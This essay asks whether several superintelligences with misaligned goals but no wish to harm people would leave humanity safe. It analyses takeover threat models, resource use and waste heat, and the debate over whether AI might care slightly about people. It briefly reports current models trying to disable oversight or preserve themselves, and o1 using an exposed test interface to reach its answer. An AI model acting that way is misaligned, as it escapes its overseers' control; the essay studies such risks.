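# Would several misaligned superintelligences that mean no harm leave humanity safe?

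## What the question assumes and what would count as safe

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every task, including planning and research. Nobody has built one, but philosophers and computer scientists have written about such systems for decades because a machine that could out-plan any government or company would have great influence over what happens to people. Much of this writing is about a single system, but some is about several at once, built by different companies or states, whose goals differ from ours but include no wish to hurt anyone. The question is whether people would be safe among them.

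A misaligned system has goals that differ from what the people affected by it want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses a narrower definition, in which the goals differ from what the designers want. The wider definition suits a world of several systems, because a system that faithfully serves its designers may still work against everyone else. Developers could produce a misaligned system without meaning to, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this could happen. In goal misspecification, the instructions allow an interpretation that nobody intended. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a different goal from the intended one but behaves well throughout training and testing, because both goals produce the same behaviour until circumstances change.

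In a unipolar world, one system holds decisive power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls such a system a singleton, meaning that it faces no significant intelligent rival and can set policy for the whole world alone. In a multipolar world, several systems hold comparable power and each has to take the others into account. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects something closer to a multipolar world because he thinks AI breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

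Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, took LeCun's premise from an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break the guests' opinions about AI risk into chains of premises. LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how fast AI will gain new abilities and whether anyone could recover from a failure. Other critics reject the starting point. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, cannot create superintelligent AI. The question about safety is therefore about what would follow if several such systems existed, and the evidence consists of arguments, models and observations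 of much weaker machines.

### Why ability does not settle goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any degree of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system seeks for its own sake. It implies that a system clever enough to run the world would not necessarily treat people well. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can be as useful for counting sand as for medicine.

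Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about what is possible and doesn't estimate how likely developers are to produce any particular goal, although Bostrom thinks a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build in than human values. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) concludes that good goals will not emerge automatically as a system gets smarter, so somebody has to design them.

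The best-known objection, from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, is that the standard case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines could escape human control is about general intelligence, which plausibly includes the ability to reflect on a goal and drop it if it is silly. They argue that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching whatever goal one already has. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both steps of the argument. The reply looks right about danger, because a system that plans, persuades and engineers better than any person has the abilities it needs to get its way, even if it never questions whether its goal is worthwhile.

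More recently, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) drew on biology to dismiss as highly unrealistic the well-known scenario in which an AI turns the whole Earth into paperclips. It argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a fair reason to doubt that intelligence ever comes without values. It is less reassuring about which values would come with it, since the values in question serve the organism's own survival and growth, and human welfare has no obvious place among them.

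The environment may matter too. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, in which almost any pairing of ability and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak version, in which each pairing is possible in at least one environment. Its counterexamples apply only to the strong version. A world of rival superintelligences is a rather unusual environment, and some goals may last longer in it than others.

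### Why different goals lead to similar means

Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that some of a superintelligence's behaviour is predictable even if goals can vary widely, and that a system with harmless goals can still do harm. His standard example is a chess robot. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them. It could play better with more energy, matter and computing power, so it also has a reason to acquire them. The goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care who gets hurt in the process, as Omohundro (2009) pointed out in *AGI-08 Talk*.

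Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that a system seeks because it helps with many other goals. Bostrom expects agents with very different final goals to share several instrumental goals: staying in operation, keeping their present goals, reasoning better, improving their technology and gathering resources.

The main objection is that resources can be useful to a system without its wanting extreme amounts of them. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argued in 2024 that an action promotes a goal only by comparison with some alternative. He thinks that seizing vast power does not generally bring a goal closer than acquiring a moderate amount would, and that the seizure has drawbacks of its own. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a sufficiently superior system would need little effort to overpower people. They add that developers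 have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals, for which more resources nearly always help, and that a system with enough capacity could take the most direct route to its goal and accumulate power on the side. Even a modest goal may offer little protection. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, makes them, and then keeps using resources to check the count for as long as it has nothing better to do with them.

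Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite some evidence from experiments in which current models tried to disable oversight or preserve themselves. They caution that nobody knows how accurately a model's written reasoning represents its internal computation, which makes these cases hard to interpret.

The exchange fits a world with one dominant superintelligence better than a world with several. Overpowering people may be easy for a superintelligence, but overpowering another superintelligence may not be. Bostrom notes that agents competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to expand, and that uncertainty about rivals complicates their reasons in ways "that we do not currently fully comprehend". The *AGI Safety Literature Review* mentions, as a further exception, that an agent whose partners can respond to its goals may want to change them, for example so that it always honours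 its contracts.

### Three ways of meaning no harm

A system can cause harm without intending to. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares people to ants whose heap is destroyed to make way for a skyscraper. The builders want the skyscraper and are not trying to kill the ants. Newport quotes this comparison in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* in order to criticise the wider argument.

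The builders in this comparison correspond to an indifferent system, one that gives human welfare no weight. Such a system does not aim to hurt people, but nothing in its goals rules out hurting them, even as a means. If people might switch it off, removing them becomes a step in its plan. Bostrom observes that humans may be threats to such a system and are certainly physical resources.

A harm-averse system will not harm people as a goal or as a means to one, but it does not avoid actions that harm them as a side effect. For example, it would not harm the engineers who might switch it off, but it might still cover people's farmland with machinery.

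A slightly caring system gives human welfare a small positive weight among its other goals. Suppose it must choose between a plan that harms people and one that does not, and let *w* be the value it places on preventing one unit of harm, measured in terms of its other goals. It will choose the harmless plan only if doing so sets back those other goals by less than *w* times the harm prevented. For an indifferent system *w* is zero, so it will not accept even a trivial setback. For a slightly caring system *w* is small but positive, so it will give up a little to prevent a great deal of harm. Unlike the harm-averse system, it has no fixed rule, and it could harm people even as a means if the alternative set back its other goals enough.

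### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen harm

The harm-averse system relies on a distinction between causing harm as a means to a good end and causing it as a foreseen side effect of pursuing that end. Moral philosophers have argued over this distinction for centuries. According to the doctrine of double effect, causing harm as a side effect is sometimes permissible even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the terror bomber and may excuse the tactical one, even if the number of deaths is the same.

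The doctrine of double effect does not excuse a bomber pilot merely because he had no wish to kill civilians. The good end must be important enough to justify the harm, and plausible versions of the doctrine also require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that the agent must also accept additional risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm. A doctor cannot justify treating the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that the death was a side effect. The harm-averse system follows the doctrine's ban on using harm as a means but not these other requirements, so it could fall well short of what the doctrine requires of a bomber pilot.

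It is also difficult to say where a means ends and a side effect begins. If a system dismantles an inhabited city for its steel, the deaths contribute nothing to its plan, but they are so close to the means that it seems odd to call them unintended. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have no agreed solution. Research by Joshua Knobe also suggests that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Anyone building a harm-averse system would therefore have to specify a boundary that people draw inconsistently.

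People have often caused harm that they did not foresee. A superintelligence would do this much less often, because it would predict consequences better than any person and would foresee most of its actions' side effects. The outcome for people would then depend mainly on how much weight it gives those effects.

A counter-view is that even superintelligences would make mistakes in new situations. Practical skill comes largely from trying things and failing, and a system that attempts something radically new has no earlier failures to learn from, so it could do serious damage by accident. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024) writes that people cannot risk a superintelligent AI making confidently wrong predictions about harm, especially catastrophic harm. One answer is that a capable enough system could learn far more from existing knowledge than people have, and could make its mistakes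 in simulations first. This answer is weaker when there are several superintelligences. To simulate a rival in full, a system would have to run something as capable as the rival, which is close to building another one. The consequences that depend on how other systems react may therefore be the hardest to predict.

How much weight a fallible system gives to human welfare still matters, because avoiding errors takes effort and resources. An indifferent system has reason to guard against errors that would damage its own projects, but no reason to put effort into avoiding errors that would harm only people.

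### Survival, welfare and control

"Safe" can mean at least three things: that people stay alive (survival), that they live well (welfare), or that they can still change the course of events (control). Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly list what could make an AI takeover a catastrophe: human extinction, the loss of people's capacity to lead flourishing lives, and the loss of humanity's control over its future.

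Survival, good living conditions and control over decisions don't always go together. People might survive in poverty on whatever land and energy the machines didn't use. They might be healthy and comfortable while machines made every important decision and nobody could overrule them. They might also keep control but end up poorer because doing so meant giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to influence what happens to them, and it can occur even if their living conditions don't get worse.

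Whether comfort without control counts as safe is partly a question of values and partly a practical one. Bostrom warns against relying on a system that treats people well only because doing so currently serves its goals. If circumstances change and another course serves those goals better, its behaviour will change too. People without control would be unable to respond, and Bengio and colleagues warn that losing control could be irreversible.

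Systems that intend no harm could still cause it in three ways. First, they could use up something people need, such as sunlight, as a side effect of their activities. Second, under competitive pressure, systems that put a larger share of their resources into growth or strength tend to displace those that put in less. The standard illustration is the Production Web, an imagined economy of automated companies. Third, people could lose influence step by step without any takeover, which is known as gradual disempowerment. The grounds for hope are that some systems might care slightly about people, that people might have something to trade, and that rivals of comparable power might hold one another in check.

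## Sunlight and waste heat: what indifferent systems would use up

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that abundant resources elsewhere give an indifferent system no reason to hold back from using Earth's. He is answering technology optimists who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system offers so much more energy and material. He imagines systems that build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors that surrounds the Sun and captures nearly all of its output. Earth would stay in daylight only if the builders left a gap in the collectors. Indifferent builders would not leave one, even though they would lose very little energy by doing so.

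To leave Earth its sunlight, the systems would have to give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. At Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*², and Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc of area π*r*². Earth therefore intercepts a share of *r*²/(4*d*²), where *r* is 6.4 million metres and *d* is 150 billion metres. Yudkowsky applies the same share to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which he puts at 170 billion dollars. That comes to about 77 dollars, and a stranger can't count on getting it from Arnault just because he would hardly notice the loss.

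Readers of the post objected to the comparison. One estimated that Arnault has given about 100 million dollars to charity, and another pointed out that people would be asking to keep something they already have, which is easier to grant than a gift. Yudkowsky's point is narrower than these objections suggest. Arnault spends money on things he cares about, and he would run out before buying three billion different things at 77 dollars each. Needing little sunlight helps people only if the system puts some value on them. If it did, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because a human body runs on about 100 watts and everyone alive could be powered by 800 gigawatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs.

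Leaving the gap might also require a larger sacrifice than the geometry suggests, because the collectors would radiate some of their heat towards Earth. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated that life on Earth could continue only if the sphere lay beyond Earth's orbit, and that the planet would warm even then. A complete swarm near Earth's orbit would raise temperatures by 140 degrees, according to Business Today's *Kardashev’s Curse?*, a press report on the same research. Peters also considered a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which would collect 4 per cent of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 degrees. A full sphere that far out would need about four and a half times the area of one at Earth's distance. To spare Earth, the builders might therefore have to give up much more than 4.5 parts in ten billion, which weakens the reply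 that even a tiny amount of care would be enough.

### Whether any system would want all of it

If every superintelligence stopped after collecting a few gigawatts, Earth would keep its daylight. Yudkowsky expects at least one to keep collecting more, partly for commercial reasons. If OpenAI built an AI that retired to the woods with a small solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. Developers want systems that can cure cancer or do new engineering, and he thinks training a system on harder and harder problems makes it more tenacious.

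His main example is a security test of OpenAI's model o1. When the program the model had to break into failed to start, the model scanned the network, found a control interface the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the answer. He also mentions the chess program Stockfish, which tries to keep every pawn without anything like human passion. A version that gave pawns away when its win was secure would be possible, but no simpler to build.

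These examples show systems persisting at a task, not seeking unlimited resources. Once o1 had the answer, it had no further use for the network, and Stockfish does not try to get a faster computer. Yudkowsky would reply that neither had the chance to do much more, and that we can't infer what a system would do with great power from how it behaves without it. That is fair, but it means we can learn little from the examples, either way, about systems with bounded goals, which a limited amount of energy could fully satisfy.

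He also gives two technical arguments against relying on bounded goals. First, a system designed to stop at "good enough" might build a successor that isn't, since building one that never stops pursuing more is one way to get a good enough result. Second, training might give a system a hundred separate goals. If more energy always helps with even one of them, the system has a reason to enclose the Sun. The first argument shows only that a system could build such a successor, since many other plans would also meet its standard. The second seems stronger because it requires only one open-ended goal among many.

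*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a mathematical example of how such a want could arise. A system can pass through an instrumental stage to reach a valuable goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the training signal mistakenly gives the instrumental stage a twentieth of the goal's reward, a system that maximises its average reward will stay at that stage for good. If that stage consists of gathering resources, a small error in training could make a system with a limited task gather them indefinitely.

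Having several systems makes it more likely that at least one is open-ended. If each of ten systems independently has an 80 per cent chance of having bounded goals, the chance that all ten are bounded is only about 11 per cent. Similar training methods might make the systems alike, which would raise that chance. The bounded systems might stop an open-ended one from taking everything, but if they are indifferent to people, they would do so only to protect their own supply.

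### What happens to things the goals leave out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied a general version of the problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each, but physical limits make it impossible to increase them all indefinitely. A robot receives a goal that mentions only some of these features. Their first theorem shows that if the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the goal will be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could reduce such a feature further and use what it saved to increase something in its goal.

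Their example is an online recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer's satisfaction is the sum of these four values, and the squares of the values can add up to at most 100. If all four are equal, each can reach 5, for a total of 20. If the system's goal includes only revenue and engagement, it will raise both to about 7.1 and let the other two fall to zero, assuming zero is their minimum. The designer's total then drops to about 14.1, even though the system has maximized the goal it was given.

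The loss in this example is moderate because the neglected features can't fall below zero. The second theorem covers worse cases, in which the person's well-being falls below any given level. It requires that at least one omitted feature can fall low enough to do that much damage. Any sufficiently extreme state of the world must also be either impossible or bad for the person, which is plausible when each further gain in a feature is worth less and takes more resources. The robot's goal must always favor more of the features it includes, and the robot must pursue that goal as far as it can. The theorem doesn't cover goals that are satisfied at some threshold, so it can't settle the dispute over bounded goals.

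Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found ways to avoid the bad outcome. The robot could hold the omitted features constant, or people could give it a new goal at regular intervals, as long as the robot wasted nothing and changed the world slowly enough for them to react. People living among indifferent superintelligences would probably be unable to impose either remedy. The model contains only one robot, but it suggests that several may together use up a feature that none of them values, because none would protect it. The *Consequences of Misaligned AI Meta Review* (2020), a summary of referees' opinions for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, records doubts about whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

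In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about human preferences a designer would have to convey for a very capable system to pursue a fixed goal without causing catastrophe. The minimum is the product of two quantities. One grows with the information needed to identify a single safe outcome, and the other grows with the number of safe outcomes the goal must cover, because the designer doesn't know in advance which will be achievable. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest the product could reach millions or billions of terabytes.

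This result assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version of the theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes into clusters, but knowing the values in one cluster still reveals nothing about the others. Human preferences are surely more regular than that, so the real requirement could be much smaller. Marklund and his co-authors also show that a system with limited abilities can do some good with an imperfect goal. Under their conditions, random behaviour is safe and catastrophe happens because the system is competent. This is a reason for caution about capabilities, but it offers little protection once superintelligences exist.

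### Whether people could pay for their sunlight

Another reply to Yudkowsky is that people could trade for what they need. The economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Hours of labour | Freedonia | Sylvania |
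|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does, but one hot dog takes Freedonia as long as 2.25 buns and takes Sylvania only as long as 1.5. If Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, a price of 2 buns per hot dog, Freedonia saves an hour and Sylvania saves five.

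The calculation counts only hours of labour and assumes that the Sylvanians will survive and have somewhere to live. Suppose one of them needs a plot of land to live on and to make one hot dog an hour. If Freedonian machines could make ten an hour on the same plot, Freedonia would gain more by taking the land than by buying his hot dogs. If he owns the plot and somebody enforces his ownership, he could rent it out and live comfortably. If he is a tenant, or nobody enforces his ownership, he loses his home despite the gains from trade.

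Yudkowsky makes the same point with horses. When cars arrived, horses could still do useful work, but that work was not always worth the hay needed to keep them alive, and their owners sent some of them to glue factories. To buy Earth's sunlight, people would have to use it to produce something that superintelligences valued more than what the superintelligences could produce with it themselves. He thinks it would be odd if people could. The argument is persuasive, but it doesn't settle whether people would have enforceable property rights, which depends on how the systems deal with one another.

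The economist Thompson is more hopeful in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). He considers an indifferent superintelligence that is too strong for any government to punish. If it takes everything people have, they will produce less afterwards, so it may do better by taking a regular share, as a patient autocrat taxes his subjects instead of looting them. If rival superintelligences control other territories, people can also move, which gives each system a reason to take less.

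Thompson's condition for restraint compares three amounts. *S* is what the system gets by seizing everything once, *T* is what it gets each year from moderate taxation, and *s* is what it can get in each later year after a seizure. The system also values next year's income at a fraction δ of the same income now. It will choose taxation if δ(*S* − *s*) is at least *S* − *T*. For example, if *S* is 10, *T* is 5 and *s* is 2, δ must be at least 0.625. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet such a condition easily, because it could last for a very long time and would have reason to be patient.

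In the model, a system earns less after a seizure than it would have earned from taxation. This assumption is reasonable if people's output is the only thing of value. But if the system can earn 8 a year by covering the seized land with its own machines, taxation at 5 a year is worse however patient the system is. Thompson argues that human work would still be valuable because a superintelligence has better uses for its own attention than making zinc. This argument leaves out the land and energy that people use. The horses' work was worth less than the land and energy they used.

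### How much heat Earth can take

Superintelligences could make Earth uninhabitable without blocking any sunlight, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) notes that even a Dyson sphere must radiate as heat all the energy it consumes, except any it sends out in another form, such as radio waves. On Earth, nuclear reactors and burning fuel add to the heat that arrives from the Sun. This warming is separate from the greenhouse effect and would continue without carbon dioxide emissions.

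Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, modelled this with a simple balance between energy reaching a planet's surface and energy leaving it. Peters's figures imply that the Sun gives off about 3.9 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth intercepts 4.5 parts in ten billion of this and reflects about 30 per cent of that, so it absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Balbi and Lingam put human energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. This is about one six-thousandth of the sunlight absorbed, and its direct effect on the climate is negligible compared with that of greenhouse gases.

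Repeated doubling would change this. Energy use would have to grow about 600-fold, or a little over nine doublings, to add a tenth to the heat that Earth absorbs. In Balbi and Lingam's formula, temperature in kelvins rises with the fourth root of the heat load, so a tenth more heat raises the temperature by about 2.4 per cent. That is about 6 degrees from 255 kelvins, the temperature at which Earth radiates to space, or about 7 degrees from the average surface temperature of 288 kelvins. Neither figure includes feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air can hold. When Balbi and Lingam tested the formula against detailed climate simulations of heavily industrialised regions, it gave somewhat less warming than they did.

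At 1 per cent growth a year, nine doublings of energy use would take more than six centuries. A machine economy could grow much faster, and if its energy use doubled every year, it would reach the same level in about nine years. Greater efficiency would delay this, but a tenfold cut in waste heat offsets little more than three doublings.

Ground-based solar power would heat the planet less, because it uses sunlight that would mostly have become heat anyway. With perfectly efficient black panels, the extra heat would be about 30 per cent of the power collected. But collecting 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts would take at least 7 per cent of Earth's surface, equivalent to about a quarter of its land, and the panels would compete with farms. Systems could also move their industry into space, where there is far more energy. Waste heat is therefore mainly a danger while superintelligences still do most of their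 work on Earth.

Suppose ten systems produce equal shares of the extra heat. The table gives the warming if some of them stop using energy altogether. Warming is measured from 288 kelvins and excludes feedbacks.

| Systems that stop | Extra heat, as a share of sunlight absorbed | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6.9 degrees |
| One | 9% | 6.3 degrees |
| Five | 5% | 3.5 degrees |
| Nine | 1% | 0.7 degrees |

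If one of the ten systems stopped using energy, the extra heat would fall by only a tenth. If the other nine kept growing, they would make up the difference in about 15 per cent of the time it takes their energy use to double. With a doubling time of ten years, the shutdown would delay the warming by about eighteen months.

### Harms one owner can avert and harms that need general restraint

A single system that owned a Dyson sphere could keep Earth in daylight by leaving a gap, and one that controlled a stretch of farmland could preserve it by not building there. One system's decision is enough in these cases because it has exclusive control over something people need. But waste heat spreads through shared air and water, so nearly all the systems would have to limit how much they release. The same is true of pollution in the atmosphere or oceans.

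A system that left a gap in its collectors for Earth's sunlight might struggle to stop rivals from filling it with their own. A Dyson swarm could also have many owners from the start. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) suggests that one might arise without central planning, as many groups added collectors to meet their own growing needs. Every group whose collectors could pass between Earth and the Sun would then have to avoid blocking Earth's sunlight.

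Shared harms also weaken Thompson's case for optimism. He argues that a patient superintelligence would limit its pollution to protect the people it taxes, but in that part of his model a single system dominates and bears the whole loss. With ten systems, each bears only part of the loss it causes. Suppose a new data centre earns its owner 3 units, and its heat does 10 units of damage, shared equally among the ten systems. The owner bears 1 unit of the damage and gains 2 overall, so it builds the centre, although the group loses 7. Thompson's other safeguard is that people can move to a rival's territory, but this doesn't protect them from heat, because the rival's territory warms too.

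A harm-averse system would be no safer than an indifferent one in this respect, because the warming from its waste heat is only a side effect of its work.

Superintelligences might be better than governments at agreeing on limits and enforcing them. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay on why advanced AI would probably dismantle the Sun for its mass and energy, allows that a coordinated group of systems might be more cautious than competing ones about steps that are hard to reverse. It still predicts that the coordinated group would dismantle the Sun. An agreement to limit waste heat might not protect people either. The systems would have their own reasons to prevent overheating, since machines need cooling and solar panels work less well when hot. But indifferent systems would set the limit to suit their equipment, and machines can work at temperatures that would kill people and their crops.

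## Systems that care a little: whether slight concern would protect people

A system that cared slightly about people might spare them if it had to give up little enough to do so. Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, debated this in 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum, and others have continued since. Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an indifferent superintelligence would kill everyone. Christiano replied that the real question was whether an AI would be indifferent.

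### Why a tiny preference might be enough

Christiano estimates that a very advanced system would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. Most of that gain would come from saving time. Expanding as fast as possible would wreck Earth's environment, and he guesses that keeping the planet livable would delay the system by closer to a month than a year. A month's delay would make little difference to a system that plans to use other galaxies, because the expansion of the universe takes billions of years to carry most of them out of reach.

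Soares mentions two other gains. The system could burn living things for fuel. He recalls, without rechecking, that a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. The system could also stop people from building a second superintelligence that might threaten it. Christiano considers both gains negligible for a very powerful system. Another participant added that even giving every person several superintelligent guards would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

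If the gain is this small, even a tiny preference outweighs it. A system willing to use a millionth of its resources to keep people alive would spare them, but one with an equally small preference for a world without people would not. Christiano therefore thinks the outcome depends mainly on what the system wants to happen to people, and very little on what it could make out of them.

He expects most minds to have some preference of this size. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and he thinks most societies would willingly spend far more than that to protect the environment, treat fictional characters well or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

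Christiano was still not confident that people would survive. In 2023 he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano’s doom model*, a post that charts his estimates from the same year, gives a 22 per cent chance of a takeover and an 11 per cent chance that most people die because of one, which also implies that about half of takeovers would be that deadly. Elsewhere in the discussion he called 50 per cent a much more reasonable guess than 95 per cent for the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone. The 50 per cent figure is only rough, because killing billions, most people and everyone are different outcomes. He thought indifference was a less likely cause of death than war between AI systems, weak systems that kill people in order to win, or systems with preferences that conflict with human survival.

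### When slight care buys nothing

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, developed Christiano's side of the argument in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). One reader objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a little on it. Someone who values a peach at 5 dollars and an apple at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples.

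Suppose there are a billion galaxies within reach and saving Earth means giving up one of them. If the system values every galaxy equally, it will save Earth only if it values people more than a whole galaxy of whatever it likes best, no matter how many other galaxies it has. A weaker concern can be enough if each further galaxy is worth less to it than the one before. For example, if the value of its holdings grows with their logarithm, the billionth galaxy is worth about 700 million times less than the second, so a very weak concern for people is enough.

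Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means caring enough to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources. That answers the objection by definition but leaves open how many systems would care that much. He also pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth for an extra galaxy. This reply is better because it suggests that a mind can refuse an act without weighing it against every other use of the same resources. Another commenter thought superintelligences were unlikely to share this human trait, since ignoring such large quantities would make them worse at other tasks.

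Impatience could also outweigh a slight concern for people if keeping them alive meant delay. If a system values the future 10 per cent less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the value of everything it hopes to gain by nearly 0.9 per cent, or almost nine million times a billionth. Greenblatt lists impatience among the reasons why a small motivation might fail. He adds that a system might never get around to such a low priority, as often happens with people and organisations. He puts the chance that AIs which had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive at about 85 per cent, and the chance that such a motivation would not be enough at about 20 per cent. Together these give a roughly 70 per cent chance that the motivation exists and is enough to prevent mass death from industrial growth.

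### Whether AI systems would care at all

The only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed are human, and Christiano points out that humans care a little about creatures too weak to bargain with them. He thinks humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to helping such creatures get what they want. He was therefore surprised that Soares and Yudkowsky were confident an AI would have less than a millionth of that concern.

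Yudkowsky answers, in Christiano's summary, that human kindness depended on about ten accidents of our history. For example, our ancestors had to trade favours, lived among allies and used empathy to predict one another. Christiano instead concluded from the list that if ten separate factors each contributed some kindness, other minds would probably have a few such factors of their own. For example, AI systems learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and developers reward them for behaving kindly.

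Christiano found one argument on the other side compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very clever, and it might have removed kindness if it had continued long after they became clever. Developers, by contrast, keep training AI systems as they become more capable. Christiano thinks this would remove kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage during training.

Soares thinks that making a superintelligence care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is less pessimistic about the starting point, because current models learn human concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in training, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. He still thinks it quite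 plausible that their motives are strange in ways nobody has yet seen.

The human example is weaker evidence than Christiano suggests. People spend money on animal welfare, but much more on meat, milk and eggs. A system could likewise have a small concern for people and a stronger wish to use them for something. Christiano accepts that such preferences are possible, and his 50 per cent includes them.

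### Caring about an altered version of people

In his main reply, Soares said he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something similar to humans, but he didn't count it as survival if the system replaced people with an improved copy. Humans trying to preserve nature might similarly keep the forests and rivers but end the suffering of wild animals, and the result would be quite different from the nature they set out to preserve.

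In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a second post of his from 2023, he gave an example about fish. He might pay 5 dollars to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same 5 dollars could instead help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship, which fits better with his other values. The low price doesn't protect the fish as they are, because a slightly different project that he prefers costs the same.

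Christiano thought most people would behave differently. If they tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated the help, they would try something else. Ordinary ideas of respect include letting others run their own lives, so a helper doesn't need a complete theory of what is good for someone to avoid killing them. Another commenter asked why a helper worried about getting it wrong couldn't simply leave the creatures alone.

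Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that kindness would keep its present meaning as a mind became far more capable. He compared it to caring about gods, since a person who stops believing in gods stops doing anything for them but doesn't feel that a value has been given up. Similarly, a superintelligence might conclude that "what existing humans want" was a confused idea and care about something else. One reply was that a kind system would foresee this and avoid any process of reflection with a horrifying result. Habryka answered that the system might not be horrified by a result that would horrify people.

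Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine an AI with millions or billions of preferences, one of which is for free people to get what they want. They expect the other preferences to distort that one. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them in some ways too, just as a conservationist with enough power might rid mosquitoes of malaria.

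Even an undistorted preference could go wrong, because there are many ways to give people what they want. The system might grant every wish within a small energy budget until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might copy everyone's brain into a simulation and leave them alone, and the first person to master the environment could then rule it forever. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not as predictions. Their best guess is that an AI would not acquire such a preference at all.

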